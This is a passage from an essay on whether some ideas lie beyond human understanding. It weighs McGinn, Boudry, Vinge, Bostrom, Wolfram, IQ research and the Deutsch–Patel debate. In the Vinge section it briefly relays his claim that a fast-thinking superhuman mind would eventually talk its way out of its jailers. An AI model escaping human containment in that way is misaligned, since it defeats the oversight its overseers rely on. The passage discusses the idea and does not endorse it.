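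Nobody has done this to a child, and the example is about seeing rather than understanding. An adult who knew about the device could work out the order of the fibers and use a computer to unscramble the picture. Better evidence for closure would be a theory, produced by some other kind of mind, that kept making correct predictions even though capable people with good tools and plenty of time could not understand why it worked. Even then, they might only be slow. The evidence would be much stronger if a tested account of how people form concepts implied that they could not understand the theory, just as counting states shows why an eight-state machine fails at nine depths of brackets. McGinn's conjecture is an account of this kind, but it has not been tested.

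### Brains with tools

Boudry and colleagues reply that pessimists are often unclear about whose limits they mean. A brain can do much less alone than with scaffolding such as tools, notations, computers and other people. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but instruments can turn it into something visible. No scientist could model the earth's climate in her head, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists detected the Higgs boson particle in 2012, but the scientific community understands it collectively. They also see no obvious end to the ways these aids can be combined.

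Scaffolding is a good way to overcome limits of speed and memory, but it is less clear that it can overcome the kind of limit McGinn proposes. We take in an instrument's results through our senses, so if we cannot get from what we perceive to the concept we need, perceiving more may not help. Other people may not help either. A thousand people born blind do not, between them, know what red looks like. A research group can divide up a long proof, but dividing the work does not supply a step that no member can understand.

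Mathematics may be a different kind of aid, because it lets people work with concepts not copied from anything they have seen. Boudry and colleagues use quantum mechanics, a theory built on such concepts, as their test case.

### Quantum mechanics as a test

In ordinary life, a second way for something to happen never makes it less likely, but in quantum mechanics it can. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, and that with either route alone the chance of arrival is one in four. Each route has a number called an amplitude, and the chance of arrival with both routes open is the square of the sum of the amplitudes, not the sum of the two chances. (Amplitudes are in general complex numbers, and the chance is the square of the sum's size, but positive and negative numbers are enough here.) If both amplitudes are ½, the sum is 1 and the particle is certain to arrive. If one is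 ½ and the other is −½, they cancel and the particle never arrives, even though it sometimes would if one of the routes were blocked.

Anyone can do this arithmetic, but it is hard to picture what the particle is doing. Boudry and colleagues therefore ask whether pessimists would call the quantum world closed to us. If so, we can have extremely accurate science about something that is closed to us, and we might have an equally good theory of consciousness and still find it just as strange. If not, being baffled by consciousness is weak evidence that it is closed.

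Boudry and colleagues also argue that our intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics can improve, even if the theory may never feel completely natural to experts. Physicists borrow from what they already understand, such as ordinary waves, which explain a good deal of how quantum particles scatter. One comparison can also build on another. Ernest Rutherford modeled the atom on the solar system, which people had once found just as hard to accept, and Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain. The theory also has different mathematical versions that make the same predictions but suggest different pictures. A beginner has to trust the calculation, while an expert can often tell that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake.

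This is good evidence that an idea can be useful long before it feels natural, and that the feeling can change. It does not refute McGinn, because his 1989 argument relies on claims about how we form concepts as well as on how confused we feel. In a footnote, McGinn suggested that the stranger parts of quantum theory might lie just within the bounds of human understanding, and said that consciousness was a different kind of mystery. No past success, including quantum mechanics, can show that nothing is closed to us. The example is stronger evidence against the claim that new concepts come only from extending what we observe, since it is hard to see what observable thing an amplitude is an extension of.

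### Walls, swamps and computer chips

Boudry and colleagues think scientific progress is more likely to keep getting harder than to reach a point where it has to stop. They compare the limit to a swamp, rather than the wall people often imagine. The physicist Max Planck similarly wrote that every advance makes the next task harder and demands more division of labor.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). One of their examples was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They estimated research effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Maintaining that rate of doubling took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher, measured as percentage growth,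 therefore fell by about 7 percent a year, or by half roughly every ten years.

These figures fit the picture of a swamp, but they do not show that human minds cause it. As transistors shrank, building them required more precise and expensive equipment, which any mind would have needed. Engineers also tend to try the easier improvements first, so a far more intelligent species might see its returns fall as well. Human limits may explain some of the decline, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, but the shortage could be of time rather than ability. To measure how much of the decline is due to our minds, we would need to see how a different kind of mind did on the same problems with the same equipment.

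The result also depends on what counts as progress. An early microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors, while chips in 2014 could have billions, so later doublings added far more transistors than early ones. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously.

Falling research productivity can still stop progress in practice, even if people could understand every remaining problem. If productivity kept halving every ten years, sustaining the old rate of doubling for another century would take about a thousand times as many researchers. An industry that began with 100,000 researchers would need about 100 million, far more than it could realistically train or pay.

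### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on the pessimists. For each supposed mystery, they say, pessimists should show that no possible combination of aids, including those nobody has invented yet, will bring us any closer to a solution. They add that McGinn would have to understand consciousness, the human mind and why the two do not fit together, although on his own view he cannot know that much about consciousness.

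This is a fair reply to McGinn's claim that human intelligence will never explain consciousness. The claim covers future tools as well as present ones, and he has not shown that every new way of forming concepts would run into the same obstacle. The charge that he contradicts himself is less convincing. A person can know that their methods won't reach an answer without knowing what the answer is, just as the blind physicist can know that she is missing something about red.

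The burden is too heavy for a more modest pessimist, who says only that some truths are probably closed to us and does not claim to know which. Boudry and colleagues themselves accept that some parts of reality may never be fully understood. The requirement that a solution bring us "closer" is also easy to meet. We can learn more and more from brain scans about which brain activity goes with which experience without answering McGinn's question of how the activity produces the experience.

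Optimists also need to justify their claim that people with the right tools can understand everything. That claim includes tools nobody has invented, and a long record of success cannot prove it. Boudry and colleagues make the more defensible claim that it is too early to declare any particular subject closed to the human mind, which leaves open whether any subject is.

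## The view that humans stand just past a threshold with higher levels above

McGinn thinks that becoming smarter would not by itself help people grasp a closed concept. Other writers expect greater intelligence to make an enormous difference. They think humans are only just clever enough for general reasoning and that far more intelligent minds are possible.

Proponents of this view mean different things by "above". Some claim only that a mind above ours would do what people do, but better. Some add that it would have new concepts, which people lack but might learn. A few suggest that it would have concepts nobody could explain to us. Egan and Deutsch can accept the first two claims, but they deny that any of its concepts would be impossible to explain.

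### Vinge's fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the most direct argument that speed is not what matters. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that only thinks faster. Such a mind could still be dangerous. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you could plan for a year in what felt to them like half a minute, and Vinge had little doubt that you would eventually talk your way out. But "strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking. To show the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce a single human insight.

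The expected answer is no. To reach a conclusion about people, the argument needs three premises.

1. Running a mind faster changes how soon it has a thought, but not which thoughts it can have.
2. A dog would never reach human insights, however long it lived.
3. Some possible minds stand to us as we stand to dogs.

If all three are true, no amount of extra speed would bring a human to those minds' insights.

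Someone who agrees with Aaronson that past a certain point every machine can simulate every other will reject the comparison between us and dogs. Dogs seem to lie below that point, since they cannot follow an arbitrary set of rules or keep notes, as people can. Speeding up a dog would then be like speeding up the eight-state machine, which would read brackets sooner but still get them wrong, while a fast human is like a fast clerk. This reply weakens the argument by making the dog poor evidence for a mind that stands to us as we stand to dogs, but it does not rule out such a mind.

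The dog's dull life may also explain part of the intuition, since a thousand years in a kennel offers very little to learn from. A fairer test would include a thousand years of good teaching, but most people would still doubt that the dog could learn algebra.

Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. So he thought the dog lacked the right wiring, and that speed could matter a great deal once it had it. Deutsch could agree, since he thinks very fine surgery might turn a chimpanzee into a person. They differ over whether rewiring a human could have a comparable effect.

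In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) uses the same dog example to make a different argument. He writes that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, so faster computer chips will not by themselves produce runaway growth in machine intelligence. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training.

Vinge's essay also includes a claim that applies directly to people. He thought that a mind whose capacity never grows cannot live forever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. If he is right, ten thousand years would help the mathematician less than it seems. A machine that follows fixed rules, has a fixed number of states and takes in nothing new must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. But, as with the brackets, a brain has too many states for this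 to matter in practice, and new observations or a growing notebook would break the loop. Vinge's figure of a few thousand years is therefore a guess about human memory and interest.

Vinge suggested that strongly superhuman minds would be beyond us. He ended his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of God as mind that has passed "beyond the scale of our comprehension". Yet he expected such minds to have features that are easy enough to describe, such as merging with one another or copying parts of themselves. We might be able to understand what such a mind discovers even if we cannot imagine being one.

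### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses three categories, compared with Vinge's two. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarizes Bostrom's three.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, is a computer copy of a brain running ten thousand times as fast as the original. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four hours at that speed is about four and a half years of thinking.

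A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. But dividing the work does not always save much time. Someone who thought and typed ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people would find it only a little sooner than one. The reading-group notes suggest that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could. A group may have more varied knowledge, but one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

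Bostrom's remaining category is quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Such a system can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks we can do. Bostrom supports the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. The second comparison does not clearly describe a higher level, because someone who cannot recognize faces may be as clever as anyone else and can often identify friends by their voices or clothes.

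Bostrom separates what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly. A quality superintelligence might solve a problem that a sped-up human could not, but the sped-up human might build a quality superintelligence to solve it. Bostrom therefore thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach. This means that they could get the same problems solved, though the person who built the machine might still not understand its solution.

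Egan would object that a quality superintelligence only does quickly what a person with a notebook could do slowly. Bostrom can agree and still call the difference one of quality, because his claim is about what is possible "in practice", and nobody has a billion years to spend on a problem.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) says that better designs and learning algorithms may matter even more than extra processing power and memory, though they are harder to predict. He lists creativity, social intuition and wisdom among the abilities he means by intelligence, but the blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) criticizes him for never defining the term. The post defines intelligence as using information to make decisions that save energy on a task. By that definition, a mind could be vastly more intelligent than ours just by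 wasting less energy, even if it had no concepts that we lack.

Bostrom claims that minds far more able than human minds are possible. His account of quality superintelligence also allows for new concepts, but he gives no argument that people could never learn them.

### The least clever species that could do it

In another passage that organism.earth reproduces, Bostrom says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says we filled that role because we got there first, not because we were especially well suited to it.

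The reasoning seems to be that evolution raised our ancestors' abilities gradually, and that once they were clever enough to start a civilization, they did so before natural selection had time to make them much cleverer. On this view, we are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilization. Similarly, if a growing child takes biscuits from a high shelf as soon as she can reach it, and the first one disappeared yesterday, she is probably only just tall enough.

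That inference fails if someone put the biscuits on the shelf only yesterday, because she might have been tall enough for years. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. If the first humans already had the necessary ability, our species had it for about 96 percent of its history without farming. Perhaps humans needed a steadier climate, larger populations or techniques that took many generations to build up, in which case they could have been well above the minimum all along.

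Bostrom's own figures show how much economic growth can speed up while human brains stay nearly the same. In 5000 BC, he writes, the economy took about two centuries to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. It now takes ninety minutes, which is more than a million times faster. A civilization's achievements are therefore a poor measure of its members' brains.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that a single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Bostrom thinks our brains still account for much of our advantage over other animals, because even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills that no other animal has. But a small band also inherits a language and the techniques of earlier generations. The threshold he has in mind may be one that a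 brain and a culture reach together, and nobody knows how much the brain has to contribute.

There may also be no single sharp minimum of intelligence for starting a civilization. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the assumption that human-like intelligence was a unique leap in evolution. It cites a comparison of species that found some precursor in other animals for every higher human mental ability. If several abilities grew gradually, a species might have been able to start a civilization with more of one and less of another.

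Even if Bostrom is right that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization, we can't directly infer from that how much higher minds can go. Bostrom believes that higher levels are possible, and says there is no reason to think that we have reached "the apex of cognitive effectiveness" for a biological creature. Deutsch could accept this claim about more ability, because even the least clever species able to build a civilization might be able to understand anything, given enough time.

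### How wide is the human range?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a fool and Einstein would be very close together on a line of intelligence that began with mice and chimpanzees and continued past humans. Bostrom agrees, and calls the two minds "nearly indistinguishable". People often think of intelligence instead as a line with the fool at one end and Einstein at the other.

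Yudkowsky's case depends on genetics. A complicated organ needs many genes that work together, but sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Natural selection can therefore add a part that depends on others only when nearly everyone already has those others. As a result, healthy people, including geniuses such as Einstein, share almost the same brain design and differ mostly in its details. Yudkowsky thinks the difference in design between humans and chimpanzees matters far more than the differences among people.

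This is a good argument that human brains are similar, but similarity of design does not determine how far apart two minds are in ability. That distance depends on the scale, as Walsh points out in his discussion of exponential growth. Scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the score by ten, but the two lowest almost touch on an ordinary scale. Test scores only rank people, so they can't be used to choose between these scales. Humans bunch together far above chimpanzees if we count the subjects a mind can learn something about, but if we count original theorems proved in a lifetime, most humans score zero, as chimpanzees do, and a few score in the hundreds.

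Nor does a narrow human range show that there is much room above it. Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that the line continues.

He and the AI researcher Nate Soares admit that the measurement problem is serious. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say there is no mature formal theory of generality. They roughly define a mind as more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they cannot say how to count environments or measure their difficulty.

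In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence. It scores an agent on how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the weights depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment, and no general procedure can find that length. Even an exact score would be a single number, so we could use it to tell that one mind did better than another, but not whether the better one had a concept the other could never learn.

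Yudkowsky and Soares think generality comes in degrees. The chess computer Deep Blue could play only chess, while a later program based on the Go-playing system AlphaGo could also learn other games, but could not go out and buy milk. They also compare two people new to a town: Alice, who memorizes the routes to the shops and her office, and Beth, who studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could plan streets for another town. The example shows why a better method can be worth more than speed. It does not show that such methods can't be taught, since Alice could study the map too.

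They also say that human intelligence is not universal, because people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best machines, at least within the time limits of a game. Deutsch could accept this example without giving up his view, because it concerns skill under time pressure and he claims only that people could eventually understand why the machine's moves are good.

### Is generality all-or-nothing?

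Other writers on AI disagree that generality comes in degrees. They say a mind that can work in any domain must be able to model any situation, however unfamiliar, which they think requires Turing completeness. It must also be able to plan with a model it has just built, without first learning by trial and error what works.

These writers think a mind either has the ability to plan or lacks it, because a machine is either Turing complete or not. Someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe, but was told the rules and given an hour to think, would probably notice quite soon that the center square is useful and, without any practice, win most games against a machine that moves at random. A pocket calculator, by contrast, has no possible state in which it has just learned a new branch of physics.

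That last step is doubtful, because an ability can come in degrees even when something it requires does not. Being alive, for example, is also all-or-nothing, or nearly so, and nobody can run without it, but some people run faster than others.

Critics accept there is a sharp threshold but think it is very low. A simple controller with enough writable memory is past it, as are ordinary computers and, on this view, many animals. General planning methods are not new. AIXI, for example, is a mathematical design for an agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings. It needs unlimited computing power, and the critics say practical approximations have not brought improvements to match its generality. They conclude that once a system has a minimal architecture, progress comes from more memory, better algorithms and more accumulated knowledge. Humans pulled ahead of other animals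 because language and culture let them pass knowledge on.

The all-or-nothing side replies that language and culture would be of little use to a mind that could not plan with a concept somebody had just described to it. The critics answer that other animals may plan with their own concepts but have nobody to describe new ones to them. Evidence from other primates is relevant but may not settle the disagreement.

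Neither side gives much support to the idea of a series of further thresholds above humans. If generality is all-or-nothing, people already have it, and if the critics are right, our ancestors passed the only sharp threshold long before they were human. Both accounts allow for minds far more able than ours. The critics' account also leaves open the possibility that people could carry out some better algorithm but never understand it.

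### What a bigger brain might hold

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons, about a thousand times as many as ours, might do. He agrees with Aaronson about computers. He thinks most systems above a low threshold can carry out computations as sophisticated as any. But brains do something narrower. They turn a large amount of sensory information into a few decisions, and they need shortcuts to do it.

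An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a century without following it day by day. Wolfram thinks many other systems, including some very simple programs, have no general shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility. Even these systems have some regularities, which he calls pockets of reducibility, and he thinks our concepts correspond to pockets that people have found and care about.

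Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words each, and a bigger brain might use millions. It could say in one word what we say in a long phrase, and with more working memory it could follow more deeply nested phrases. It might also notice connections between distant fields that no person knows well enough to compare. Wolfram calls this fundamentally beyond us, but we might still understand such a connection once it was found. For example, a bigger brain that saw that an idea from relativity fits biological evolution might be able to explain why to a biologist.

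He also expects a bigger brain to reach higher levels of abstraction. In mathematics, people start with numbers, go on to functions and then study whole spaces of functions. Wolfram has watched people learn the more abstract parts of a programming language he designed. They typically spend months or years on particular cases before suddenly grasping the general idea, and they can usually move up only one level at a time. Yet once he understands them, most higher abstractions do not feel structurally different to him, and education alone is now enough to learn some ideas that seemed obscure when he began about forty years ago. These observations fit Egan's view fairly well. Wolfram suspects that some steps also need a more capable brain, but he has no test to distinguish them from steps that nobody has yet learned to teach.

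Wolfram's most surprising example is the combinator, a symbol with a fixed rule for rearranging whatever follows it. Two combinators, K and S, are enough to express any computation. K keeps the first of two items and drops the second, so K a b becomes a. S gives its third item to each of the first two, so S a b c becomes a c (b c). Applying these rules to S K K a gives K a (K a), and then a, so S K K leaves its input unchanged. Those steps are easy to check, but the expression for adding two numbers is almost unreadable. Wolfram suspects that combinators are "fundamentally beyond all brain-like systems". If he is right, a bigger brain of the same kind would have this limit too.

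Wolfram makes both claims, about more ability and about new concepts, and tentatively suggests that we might not fully understand some of those concepts. A bigger brain could presumably explain them to us roughly, as we would to a five-year-old. But we might not grasp many of its abstractions, just as a dog listening to people discuss philosophy recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". This comparison has the same weakness as Vinge's, because people, unlike dogs, can ask what a word means.

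### How much room is left?

Carlsmith argues that human mental abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles per second. Signals travel through the brain at no more than a few hundred meters a second, while light in a computer network can carry them about a million times faster. He also points out that people and species vary in ability, and that machines already beat humans at calculation and many games.

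Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. His argument for greater ability is strong, but most of the limits he lists concern speed, memory or reliability. A reader could therefore accept it and still agree with Deutsch that people can understand anything.

Walsh is less sure how much room there is. He writes that intelligence may have limits that come from its complexity. He sees no reason to think humans are near such a limit, but also no reason to think it must be far above us. Each improvement might also be smaller than the last. If a machine with an ability of 100 gains 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it can improve forever without reaching 200. Even so, in 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he doubted only that its intelligence would then grow explosively.

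Working memory shows how such a limit could arise. Bostrom thinks machines could clearly have far more of it than people do, but a commenter on the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that using it might take a lot of computation. Suppose a mind has to compare every pair of items it is holding. Five items make 10 pairs, and a machine a million times as fast as a person could compare all the pairs among nearly 4,500 items in the time a person takes over five. If the mind instead has to try the items in every possible order, five items have 120 orders, eleven have about 40 million, and twelve have about 479 million, so the same machine could handle only eleven items in that time.

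## How a threshold of intelligence would differ from average IQ

An IQ score only shows how a person performs relative to other people, so on its own it can't show whether they are above or below a fixed level of ability. By contrast, we can state a machine's limit, such as handling at most eleven items at once, without comparing it with other machines.

To make an IQ test, psychologists give the questions to a large, representative sample of the population, usually one age group at a time. They rank the sample by number of right answers, then match each rank to a point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores half the sample gets 100, someone who outscores about 84 percent gets 115, and someone who outscores about 97.7 percent gets 130. Harder questions would lower everyone's raw score, but the average IQ would still be 100 because the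 scoring method sets it there.

IQ scores rank people against each other, as finishing places rank runners in a race. The middle runner of ninety-nine comes fiftieth whether the race was fast or slow, and the places alone don't show whether anyone ran a mile in under four minutes. A threshold of intelligence, if there is one, is a fixed level, like the four-minute mark.

### When everyone's raw score rises

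In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that people in many countries had been getting more IQ test questions right with each generation. This rise, called the Flynn effect, was equivalent to roughly three IQ points a decade. Average IQ stayed at 100 because test-makers kept comparing people with newer samples.

Suppose that understanding a certain idea requires the ability to answer 45 questions on a 60-question test. In 1930 the average person answers 35, with a standard deviation of 10, so the threshold is at an IQ of 115 and about 16 percent of people reach it. Over the next sixty years the average rises by 12 questions, or 18 IQ points on the 1930 scale. The average person now answers 47, and about 58 percent of people reach the threshold. After rescoring, average IQ is still 100, but the threshold has fallen from an IQ of 115 to 97.

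The example assumes that a right answer shows the same ability in both years, which is doubtful. The real gains were large on abstract pattern puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent, and part of the gains may have come from greater familiarity with that kind of puzzle. Still, a population could cross a fixed threshold without any change in its average IQ.

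### Finding an idea and understanding it

The average is also a poor guide to how many people have a rare ability. Suppose only people at least three standard deviations above the mean can discover a particular idea. In a country of ten million, that is about 0.135 percent of people, or 13,500. If everyone's ability rises by one standard deviation, the same level is only two standard deviations above the new mean. About 2.275 percent of people then reach it, or 227,500, which is 17 times as many.

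The effect is larger for rarer abilities. For a level five standard deviations above the mean, the same rise would increase the number of qualified people about 110 times, from three in ten million to more than 300. The mean does not even have to change. If the spread of ability grew by a fifth around the same mean, more than four times as many people would reach the level that was originally three standard deviations up. (All these figures assume that ability follows a bell curve even at the extremes, where tests have few questions hard enough to check.)

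Understanding an idea that someone else has explained usually takes much less ability than finding it. It took Newton and Leibniz to work out calculus, but many teenagers now learn it. So a town with good teachers and one person who can find a new idea may get further than a town with a higher average IQ where nobody can find it. The second town can then learn the idea from the first. But if following the idea took as much ability as finding it, teaching would not spread it beyond the 0.13 percent who can find it.

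Some evidence suggests that a small number of people matter a great deal. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites research in which the ablest 5 percent of a country's people had a disproportionate influence on its innovation and economic output. Rich countries can afford better schools, so this result does not show whether greater ability caused the higher output or resulted from it. The paper also cites an argument that about a hundred scientists saved over 5.5 billion lives with discoveries such as penicillin and chlorinated water. People can drink chlorinated water safely without understanding any chemistry, but the scientists themselves built on the work of many others.

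In the mathematician's case, a more capable mind has already found the proof. It only matters whether she can follow it, not how few people could have found it.

### Does more ability stop mattering?

If there are thresholds within the human range, psychologists should be able to look for them. The best-known candidate is an IQ of about 120. According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity rises with IQ up to about that point and then stops depending on it. This is almost the reverse of a threshold for understanding a concept, which limits the people below it.

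Emanuel Jauk and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2013 with 297 adults. They fitted two straight lines to the data and had a computer search for the point where the slope changed, rather than assuming a cutoff of 120. On tests that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the slope changed at an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for having a couple of original ideas and 120 for having many original ideas. They found no such change for creative achievement. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* reports that they measured achievement by asking people to rate their own record in eight fields, including literature, science, cooking and sport, on a scale from never having tried the field to having sold work in it.

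A break that moves from 85 to 120 when the scoring changes is not good evidence of a fixed boundary in the mind. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) lists nine earlier studies, of which five reported a threshold and four did not. Weiss and colleagues then analyzed two more samples, 456 Austrian school students and 438 adults, in three ways. They found no break in either sample with any method. Creativity rose modestly with intelligence in both, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.27. Only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other scored above 120, so these samples are weak evidence about very high scores. But Weiss and colleagues point out that two earlier studies that deliberately included many gifted people also found no threshold.

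Intelligence could still be necessary for creativity without being enough for it. J. P. Guilford, the psychologist often credited with the threshold hypothesis, made this weaker claim and later rejected the idea of a threshold. Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible*, found support for the weaker claim in eight studies with 12,255 people. In such data, people with high test scores may or may not be creative, but very few with low scores are. This pattern is closer to what a threshold for understanding a concept would look like, although finding no such cases would not prove that they are impossible.

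The strongest evidence against a plateau at 120 comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed gifted children for decades. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes over 2,300 people who took the SAT, a college admissions test, by age 13, about four years earlier than usual. All were in the top 1 percent of ability, which runs from an IQ of about 137 to over 200 (Lubinski, 2016, *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity*). The researchers divided them into quarters by score and compared the quarters more than 25 years later.

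The top quarter had done considerably better than the bottom quarter. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from a company that sells IQ tests, gives odds ratios of 3.56 for earning a doctorate, 3.01 for patents and 2.31 for an income in the top 5 percent. The company misreads these as how many times likelier each outcome was. If 20 percent of the bottom quarter had earned doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that about 47 percent of the top quarter had, a little over twice as many.

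*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, a 2010 review by Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues, concludes that differences in ability within the top 1 percent still matter decades later. A person's level of ability predicted how much they achieved, and their mix of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicted in which field. Among 320 people whom the project had placed in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44 percent earned a doctorate and 15 percent held a patent. Those rates are high, but they show that exceptional ability did not guarantee either.

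Part of the difference may come from how schools treated these children. In Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, a reader relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95 percent of the participants in one such study had skipped grades or otherwise accelerated their schooling. Lubinski and Benbow partly answer this objection by reporting similar results after allowing for education level and university quality. The pattern also appears outside gifted samples. Brown (2021) used four studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and found no point at which higher scores stopped being useful. Models that allowed for curves and breaks explained only about 0.1 percent more of the variation in life outcomes than a straight line did.

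But a straight line does not rule out thresholds for particular concepts. If 1,000 ideas had sharp thresholds spaced evenly between IQs of 80 and 180, each extra IQ point would bring ten more ideas within reach, and a graph of ideas against IQ would be a straight line. People also have a limited number of years to earn doctorates and patents, so faster learning could produce the same results without any thresholds.

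### Patel and Deutsch on differences between people

If some healthy adults can't understand an idea that others can, however long they have, Deutsch is wrong that every person is a universal explainer. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if there were no further thresholds above the ablest human. Patel questioned Deutsch's claim in their interview. He said that 21 to 24 percent of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, the field Deutsch helped to found.

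Deutsch accepted that severe brain damage can prevent a person from learning, but he thought a problem affecting nearly a quarter of a population had to come from what people had learned rather than from their hardware. He compared the problem to that of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When Deutsch's relatives had to move to a foreign country, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone from a culture that has little use for formal logic would need to learn much more than a language before studying quantum computing, but Deutsch thought they could do it.

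The literacy figures are weak evidence against him. The survey tested reading in English, and the lowest level included immigrants still learning the language and people who had left school early. That level was also broad, and many people in it could add up a deposit slip. A low score measures what someone can do now, which may be much less than they could learn to do.

Patel then asked why people would choose worse test scores and lower-paid work if they could do better. Deutsch replied that this assumes the jobs differ in the ability they need, when they may differ in what people have learned or want to learn. That is a fair point about any single choice, but many people want to learn difficult mathematics, work hard at it and still fail. If we can always say they did not want it enough, no failure could count against Deutsch's view.

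Patel's better evidence came from identical twins raised in different families. He put the correlation between their IQs at 0.8, about the same as when one person is tested on two different days. Deutsch answered that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child at about the age of four, and that adults might respond, without noticing, to something about the child's appearance that identical twins share. Patel objected that this would require a trait that researchers have missed but that parents in different homes reliably react to. Deutsch replied that parents unconsciously take in a great deal about their children.

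Patel's explanation is simpler, and studies of twins who grew up together also point to a large genetic influence. Haworth, Posthuma and colleagues (2009) combined data on 11,000 twin pairs and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the difference between people with high ability and everyone else. Deutsch is right that such a figure doesn't show how genes have their effect, which could come partly through how others treat a child. But it is implausible that hardware plays no part in the difference.

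Even so, the twin studies do not refute universality. A correlation depends on how people score relative to one another, so it would stay the same if better teaching raised every twin's score by 20 points. It could also be the same whether all of the twins or none of them could learn quantum computing. Differences in hardware could also be differences in speed or memory, which Deutsch allows. A person who learns at a twentieth of the usual rate would need eighty years to finish a four-year degree, so they would fail in practice even if they could understand every concept in it.

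Yampolskiy thinks the small number of people who can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics shows that some people are more general than others. But research involves finding ideas as well as understanding them, and few people try it. A better test would be to give willing adults excellent teaching, paper and as many years as they wanted, and see whether some of them stopped making progress at the same step. If they did, that would be evidence of a threshold, though Deutsch could still ask whether different teaching or an implant would get them past it.

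### If intelligence is not one quantity

A threshold of general intelligence also requires a single scale on which minds can be placed, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that there is one in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they cannot say how to count the environments a mind can handle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that there is no neutral way to decide how much each environment or goal should count.

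The choice of weights can change which of two minds scores higher. Suppose one mind scores 90 for verbal reasoning and 30 for spatial reasoning, and another scores 50 and 60. If verbal reasoning counts for 70 percent of the total, the first mind scores higher, by 72 to 53. If it counts for 30 percent, the second scores higher, by 57 to 48.

This is less of a problem for comparing people, because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. That makes IQ a useful summary, though it leaves a lot out even among the gifted. Lubinski and Benbow report on 563 people in the top 1 percent, 160 of whom had a patent or a scholarly publication by age 48. Math and language scores at age 13 explained 10.5 percent of the variation in which kind of work they had produced, and adding spatial ability raised that to 18 percent.

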